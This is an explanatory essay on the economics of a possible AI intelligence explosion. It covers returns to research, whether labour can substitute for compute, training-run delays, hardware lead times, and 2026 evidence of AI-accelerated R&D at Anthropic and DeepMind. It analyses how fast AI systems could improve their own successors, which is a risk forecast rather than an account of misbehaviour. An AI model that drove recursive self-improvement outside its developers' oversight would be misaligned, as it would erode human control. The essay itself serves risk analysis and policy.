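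Thorstad raises a similar objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers will always build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who worked at the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. The estimates of r cover a longer period, but they describe only the part of the curve that researchers have already passed.

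Returns can fall unevenly, however. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network after years of smaller improvements. Another such new approach could raise r again for a while, and AI systems doing research might find one sooner than people would. But if r fell steadily, only the case with 20 doublings would reach the tenfold speed-up. With 13 doublings, progress would peak at nearly six times its starting pace, fast enough to fit a year of software improvement into about two months, and then begin to slow.

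## Four AI companies, 2014 to 2024: whether research labour can replace computing power

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if the extra researchers can do research, which in AI takes computing power as well as ideas. Theory seldom predicts whether a change to a language model will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If it adds a million automated researchers and no chips, it has about a tenth of a chip per researcher, before subtracting any chips used to run the automated researchers.

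Companies use far more computing power on development than on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 10 per cent of it on final training runs. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), development of the Olmo 3 language models, an open project, took 6.85 million chip-hours, compared with 1.49 million for the final runs.

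### Labour and computing power in one formula

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula called a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, whether human or automated, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour can replace computing power, not how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

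Suppose γ is 0.5, K and L both start at 1, and labour increases while computing power stays the same. Research effort then grows by these factors:

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 1.40 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

A hundredfold rise in labour therefore multiplies research effort by 30 if σ is 2, by 10 if σ is 1, and by just under 2 if σ is 0.5. If σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise research effort past a fixed limit.

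Whitfill and Wu worked out what a software intelligence explosion would require for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − γ). Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of research spending, which suggests a γ of about two-thirds and a threshold of about 3, so in their calculation fixed computing power could cut the effective r to a third of its value. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

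### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing power that will do the research it wants. In that case

computing power per employee = constant × (wage / price of computation)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of computation, a company buys 41 per cent more computation per employee when σ is 0.5, twice as much when σ is 1, and four times as much when σ is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate σ from how much companies change their computation per employee when relative prices change.

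The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took pay figures from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced computation at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They allowed for permanent differences between companies, so the estimate depends on changes within each company over time.

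This first version gave a σ of 2.58. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by spending a larger share of their money on computing. If the estimate is right, labour can replace computing power easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The second version counts experiments instead of units of computation. A test on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, so experiments might have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research computing by the computation it used to train its main models, which gives the number of full-sized experiments it could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

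The same spending can support either answer. For example, a hypothetical company starts by spending equal amounts on staff and computing. Over several years, wages double, the price of computation falls by 90%, and the computation needed for a frontier training run grows 1,000-fold. The company now spends four times as much on computing as on staff.

| What the company buys | Change in price relative to wages | Change in amount per employee | Implied σ |
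|---|---|---|---|
| Units of computation | falls to a twentieth | rises 80-fold | 1.5 |
| Frontier-sized experiments | rises 50-fold | falls by 92 per cent | 0.65 |

On the first line, computing became cheaper and the company shifted its budget towards it, as a buyer does when one input can replace another. On the second, experiments became much more expensive but the company spent a larger share of its budget on them, which suggests it could not do without them.

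### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Version | σ for units of computation | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. The margin of error for 0.89 includes 1, so that estimate cannot show whether labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

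The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, while MiniMax spent between three and four times as much.

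The headcounts also include people who do no research, and four companies are a small sample. Wages, computing power and model size all rose over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The first version rests on better data. But if units of computation were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

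### Can researchers make do with small experiments?

The disagreement is mainly about whether experiments must get larger as models do. Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that they mostly do not. Abundant AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early, choose experiments more carefully and make every part of the software more efficient. They could also work on methods that need little experimental computing, such as better tools around an existing model.

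If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so σ no longer matters, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better software improves the frontier models too, and a full-sized experiment still takes as much computation as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier-sized experiments has fallen for a decade without slowing progress. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but a weaker one against a moderate shortage, because growth in the number of researchers over the same decade could have hidden the effect.

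Other industries are a poor guide to σ for AI research. Davidson reports estimates for labour and capital that imply a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace if γ is 0.5. But those studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, so that chips would begin to hold back progress only late in an explosion. But with a σ of 0.83, a hundredfold rise in labour yields 6 times the effort, compared with 10 times if σ is 1, and a ten-thousandfold rise yields 15 times instead of 100.

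A commenter objected that the formula gives strange results. It treats labour and computing power alike, so when σ is well below 1 it also limits how much extra chips can help. Using the formula, a company whose only computer was a person with an abacus could conclude that modern chips would speed up its research only about fourfold. The ceilings in such calculations depend on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally scarce at the start.

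The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defended a similar position long before language models, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They considered the objection that a fast-thinking machine would have to wait for slow experiments, and replied that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a quicker test. They also observed that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about slow experiments. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of both talent and experimental speed at the same time, so the limit on experimental speed probably lies further off.

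The coincidence argument does not apply to computing power. A company that can buy both staff and chips will keep buying each until an extra dollar brings the same benefit from either, so it will end up short of both at once without any coincidence. Loosemore and Goertzel's first reply is stronger, since a well-chosen small experiment can sometimes replace a large one.

The best evidence on whether research labour can replace computing power comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation used for the experiments in each original paper. A quarter of the improvements needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible with no more computation than training GPT-2,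 a 2019 model, required. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

The computation needed grew 2.53-fold a year among improvements that required a substantial amount. Training runs for frontier language models have grown about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At these rates, experiments grew nearly fourfold for each tenfold increase in the size of training runs. This is about halfway between the assumptions in Whitfill and Wu's two versions, that experiments need not grow at all and that they grow in proportion to training runs.

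The comparison is rough, partly because Barnett counted only published successes and left out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that failed experiments took 10 per cent of all the computation used in the project to develop Moshi, a speech model, more than twice the share used for final training. The growth may also reflect how many chips researchers had rather than how many they needed. The 2026 figures for Olmo, Moshi and the three companies cover total computing, not the size of each experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues still consider it unclear whether the computing needed for experiments rises with the size of training runs.

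### Improvements that show up only at large scale

A small experiment is a good substitute for a large one only if its result still holds for a larger model. Sometimes it does. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But small experiments alone cannot confirm such a prediction, so someone eventually has to test it at full size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good on small models but failed on large ones.

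The opposite mistake, in which a small test hides a large benefit, may matter more. Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained small Transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half the computation.

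The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times over an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before the Transformer, but the improvements together produced a gain of only 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested themselves, but could still explain a gain of less than 100 times in small models.

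They then compared LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early style of Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
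| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The second also shows how a small experiment can mislead people. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing budget between a bigger model and more data, and they recommended too little data. The mistake made little difference at the scale they had tested but wasted more and more computation as models grew, until DeepMind published a better rule in 2022.

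Scale also affects measured progress. If a company trains a larger Transformer every year without changing the algorithm, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. There is no rise when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. This is one reason why r might be lower on fixed hardware than the historical record suggests.

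To show scale dependence, Gundlach and colleagues ran LSTM experiments that all used less than 10¹⁷ operations, then extended the trend to about 10²², a factor of more than 100,000. The resulting figure of 352 is unreliable if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. But if it is reliable, a few small experiments were enough to reveal the most important improvement of the decade, provided that researchers looked at how its advantage changed with size.

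For example, suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. A researcher who ran only the small test would discard it. Tests at 10 and 100 times the size would show it matching the old method and then becoming twice as efficient. Extrapolating that trend would suggest that it will be 32 times as efficient at a million times the original size. So experiments may need to cover a range of sizes, but not extend to the frontier. Such extrapolation fails for changes whose benefits appear suddenly. Epoch AI's example is training a model to reason at length, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

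Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the measured gain, or the reasoning methods that developers introduced after 2023. Better data might improve a model without a larger training run, and an intelligence explosion could then continue on fixed hardware.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what the teams achieve. This would avoid the main problem in the historical data, which is that labour and computing power grew together. They accept that the experiment would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of extra staff.

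AI agents would also make the test more informative. As the first table shows, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss in results from a few teams. A hundredfold increase raises it about 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. No company could hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many agents. The cheapest proposal is a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. It would rely on guesses about small changes, which reveal the least about σ.

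The trial would also have to show how large experiments need to be. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A company could combine the two by limiting some teams to experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, others to a hundredth and others to a tenth, then trying each team's best ideas at full size. If the ideas from the teams with the smallest experiments worked about as well as the rest, computing power would be a much weaker limit than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. Only the few companies that can afford spare frontier runs could do this.

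A short trial might still make computing power look harder to replace than it is. Davidson points out that σ tends to be higher over longer periods because reorganising takes time, as when a factory doubles its workers but keeps the same machines. Research teams with a hundred times as many agents would similarly need time to learn which experiments they could skip.

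## The months-long training run: how delay limits acceleration

Even a company with enough chips for every experiment would have to wait for its next model to finish training. This wait lengthens the generation time, the time from one AI system to its improved successor. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow AI progress.

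### What more researchers cannot shorten

Before a new model can help to build the next one, its developer has to go through several steps:

| Step | What more AI researchers could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | run independent tests side by side | tests that depend on an earlier result |
| Main training run | prepare better code and data | the run itself |
| Further training | write more practice tasks and better graders | the model's attempts and the updates that follow |
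| Testing | run many tests at once | trials that need weeks of operation |
| Deployment | automate nearly all of it | any approval that people have to give |

A training run is hard to split up because a neural network learns through a long series of small updates, and each update starts from the network the last one produced. More chips can share the work of a single update, but the updates still have to happen in order.

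Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put training at about three months and the gap between one frontier model and the next at one to two years. If a cycle consists of 12 months of research followed by three months of training, AI systems that do the research ten times as fast would shorten it from 15 months to 4.2, making progress 3.6 times as fast. Even if they finished the research instantly, the cycle would still take three months, so progress would be only five times as fast.

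In practice the steps overlap, because research continues while a model trains. A company with three groups of chips could start a three-month run every month and so release a new model every month. But a model released in January could not help design any run that had already started. The improvements it found would first appear in a model that began training in January and finished in April, so the generation time would still be at least three months.

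### Why training runs might get shorter

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. In 2025, it calculated that runs longer than about nine months would not be worthwhile. Developers would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued.

A longer run uses more computation, but it has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length D that must finish on a given date achieves an amount of training proportional to

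D × e^(−gD)

This is largest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 per year, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months.

If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Developers would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs during an intelligence explosion. The formula assumes that developers can't bring new algorithms into a run once it has started. It also leaves out the time needed to set up and test each model, which matters more as runs get shorter.

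### Why a fixed delay rules out singular growth

Equations for an intelligence explosion usually treat improvement as continuous. Jafari and colleagues, for example, start with separate update cycles and then let the time between them shrink to zero. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models of the time. In August 2026, Ord showed that the most extreme kind, singular growth, is much harder to get once a model includes the delay between cycles.

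Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate steps:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the system's capability after n generations, and f gives the gain from the next generation. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, sound from the loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone. Steps that short are easy to ignore, but the steps in AI development can last months.

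If each generation adds the square of the current capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. If the same rule applies continuously, capability becomes infinite at time 1. With one generation per unit of time, the stepwise version has only reached 2 by then.

A larger gain per generation cannot produce a singularity while the generation time stays fixed, because only a limited number of generations can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. With such a minimum, an r above 1 can still make progress accelerate, but it cannot produce the singularity that it always produces in the continuous equation.

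Accelerating progress is therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability after t months would be roughly e^(0.05t²) times its starting level, which is finite for every t.

### Delays that add up to a finite time

Singular growth is possible if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord proves that it requires both of these conditions:

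- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit in before a fixed date.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total, so that capability passes every finite level.

Ord illustrates them with a simplified version of an argument by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind it. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling:

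2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was continuous and used different figures. It assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years at first, and every two years once AIs supplied as much research labour as humans. The research community became infinitely large after about 5 to 21 years, depending on how much people spent on AI researchers. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over 11 years.

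The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how weak the feedback could be before the singularity disappeared. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, imagined computers doing the research that makes computers faster. Growth was singular if computing power rose as the square of knowledge, but only exponential if it rose in proportion to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then solved the equation

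dx/dt = x^p

for values of p between 1 and 2. Any p above 1 gives a singularity, though with p at 1.1 it comes ten times as late as with p at 2. Moravec also found a narrow range of rules that grow faster than any exponential without becoming singular.

A similar borderline separates speedups that keep the total delay finite from those that don't. If generation n is n times as fast as the first, the delays are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as multiples of the first delay, and their sum grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the delays are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and they add up to about 1.64.

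Near the borderline, no one could tell from measurements which kind of growth was under way. A million generations take 14.4 times as long as the first if the delays follow 1/n, and 13.5 times as long if they follow 1/n^1.01, yet only the second series has a finite total. Ord therefore considers measured returns limited evidence of what will happen later, and suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

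### How fast growth can be with a minimum delay

Growth with a minimum delay can still be very fast. Let capability double in every generation, with a first generation that takes six months and later ones that each take half as long as the one before. The delays are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and growth is singular at 12 months. If no generation can be shorter than a certain length, the results are:

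| Shortest possible generation | Generations by month 12 | Generations by month 24 | Capability at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | no limit | no value | no value: infinite at month 12 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 | 65,536 times |
| 3 months | 3 | 7 | 128 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 times |

With a one-month minimum, the fourth generation is ready at month 11.5. After that, capability doubles every month, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

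A ceiling on capability could make the delay matter less. If capability can double only 13 times, the system reaches the ceiling just before month 12 with no minimum, at month 20.5 with a one-month minimum, and at month 42 with a three-month minimum. The ceiling is the same in each case, so the delay gives people about 8.5 or 30 extra months before the system reaches it.

The example assumes that a generation brings the same gain however long it takes. A developer that has to wait three months could put three months of discoveries into its next model, so long generations might slow progress less than the table implies. On the other hand, if each generation added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth with a minimum delay would eventually become linear.

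Ord thinks exponential growth is the more plausible result. In that case, progress would first accelerate as AI systems took over the research and the generation time fell. It would then continue at a fast but steady rate before levelling off near a ceiling. Even a steady rate could be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the old pace into each year.

### Making each training run cheaper

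According to Ord, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered AI systems that make each successor slightly faster to train. If the gains were large enough and lasted long enough, the generation time would approach zero and growth would be singular. Eth and Davidson do not suggest the gains could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

Forethought estimates that the need to shorten training runs would make acceleration take about 20 per cent longer. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. On Forethought's central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling.

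Retraining slows the fastest explosions the most. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have been enough to double the pace of research, a developer that has to retrain needs two.

The 20 per cent figure assumes that runs become shorter gradually, while AI systems are still taking over the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025 but training runs still long. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model:

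| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Long training runs make the explosion take about three times as long, partly because of delay and partly because the versions with retraining set aside half the computing power for training, so research starts more slowly. Growth still becomes infinite because the model lets training continue without a break and sets no minimum length for a run. By Ord's theorem, any minimum generation time would prevent that.

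### Improving a model without retraining it

A developer can avoid waiting for a new base model by giving the existing one more post-training, the training that follows the main run. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible workaround but consider it unclear how far it can go. That depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities, which is unsettled.

Some improvements need no training. A more efficient way of running a model takes effect as soon as the developer installs it, and the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Forethought thinks that such gains, together with post-training, could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining from scratch.

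Changes to the harness have the shortest loop. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but testing the result takes longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about four hours per round. Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, because the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

If a better harness can improve each base model only so much, developing harnesses faster would bring improvements forward without producing many more of them. Suppose a company trains a new base model every three months, and a better harness can double each model's output once but no further. If the company finds that harness in a day instead of a month, it gets each doubling about a month sooner. But it still gets only four doublings a year, because it trains only four base models. Faster harness development would speed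 up progress for long only if it kept finding large gains in the same model.

### Chips and factories

Hardware improves through much slower loops. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In Ord's most extreme example, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades.

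Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the chips in use. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing at its recent rate of about 2.2-fold a year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The delay applies to a company's total stock of chips, so individual training runs could still grow faster for a time by using a larger share of it.

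AI systems already help to design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that better robots could speed up production. But even with faster design, companies would still need time to build factories and data centres. A software intelligence explosion that lasted a year or two would therefore run mostly on chips and buildings ordered before it began.

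## Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026: what the limits look like in practice

Most of the evidence on how recalcitrance would affect an intelligence explosion comes from theory, small experiments or years when AI did little research. In autumn 2026, evidence also came from two leading companies that use AI throughout their work. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its code.

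### Anthropic's doubled pace

The figure for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

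The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
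| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The result is lower when all developers are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

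METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People still direct the work, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

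Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most important one for studying recalcitrance, but it is also one of the hardest to assess from the published version.

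Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

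The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

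### How much more work a doubled pace requires

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress as a whole to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
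2. Software research needs labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the new pace the required rise is perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This agrees with Cotra's figure, which is encouraging, but self-reports are a poor check. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging such effects.

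Cotra's second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, is 1. Earlier estimates of σ ranged from below zero to 2.58, so it is worth seeing what other values would imply. With equal weights on the two inputs, and research speed proportional to research effort, the required rise in labour is:

| Speed-up in software research | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 (5/6) | σ = 0.5 |
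|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | out of reach |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | out of reach |
| 3 times | 9 times | 12 times | out of reach |

If σ were 0.5, even unlimited labour could not quite double the speed of software research. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, against a severe shortage of computing power for experiments so far. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and software normally accounts for half of it, software research has to be 1.6 times as fast. Four times as much labour would achieve that even with σ at 0.5. AI may also have made experiments use less computing power, which this calculation leaves out.

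Sustaining the doubled pace is harder than reaching it. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so a company's research input has to triple every year to sustain the old rate of software progress. Sustaining twice that rate would take ninefold growth a year. If staff and chips still provide a threefold increase, AI has to multiply the total by another three every year. A single large jump in productivity would speed up progress only temporarily.

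### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

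The share of new code generated by AI across Google as a whole rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent at the time of The Decoder's article *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, with human developers reviewing the result. One complex code migration went six times faster than a year earlier.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of systems.

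Both statements could be true. Since ideas get harder to find, a steady pace takes more research effort every year, and AI may have supplied much of the increase. AI would then be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The statement came several weeks after the report, and AI's contribution may have grown in between. The faster release schedule is weaker evidence of faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvement over more models.

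### Why much more code can bring little extra progress

The share of code that AI writes does not show how much time it saves. DeepMind's figure of 88 per cent of changes steered by people is compatible with either a small or a large speedup. If each of those changes takes people as long as before, coding becomes at most 1.14 times as fast, even if the other 12 per cent take no human time. If AI cuts the human time on each steered change by three-quarters, coding becomes about 4.5 times as fast.

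Even a large gain in coding speed shrinks by the time it reaches overall progress, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, labour and computing power matter equally in software research, and software accounts for half of all progress. The table compares coding that is four times as fast with AI help that makes researchers ten times as productive at everything:

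| Stage | Faster coding only | Help with all research work |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Speed of software research | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Speed of AI progress as a whole | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

A company in the first column would find AI used throughout its code but almost no change in its capability index. DeepMind found no *significant* acceleration, but a small one is still possible, since a rise of about 10 per cent is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between models.

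Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher that some colleagues dispute, uses this figure to estimate how much coding agents raised researchers' total output. If the new code is as valuable per line as the old, standard economic models imply that the agents more than doubled that output.

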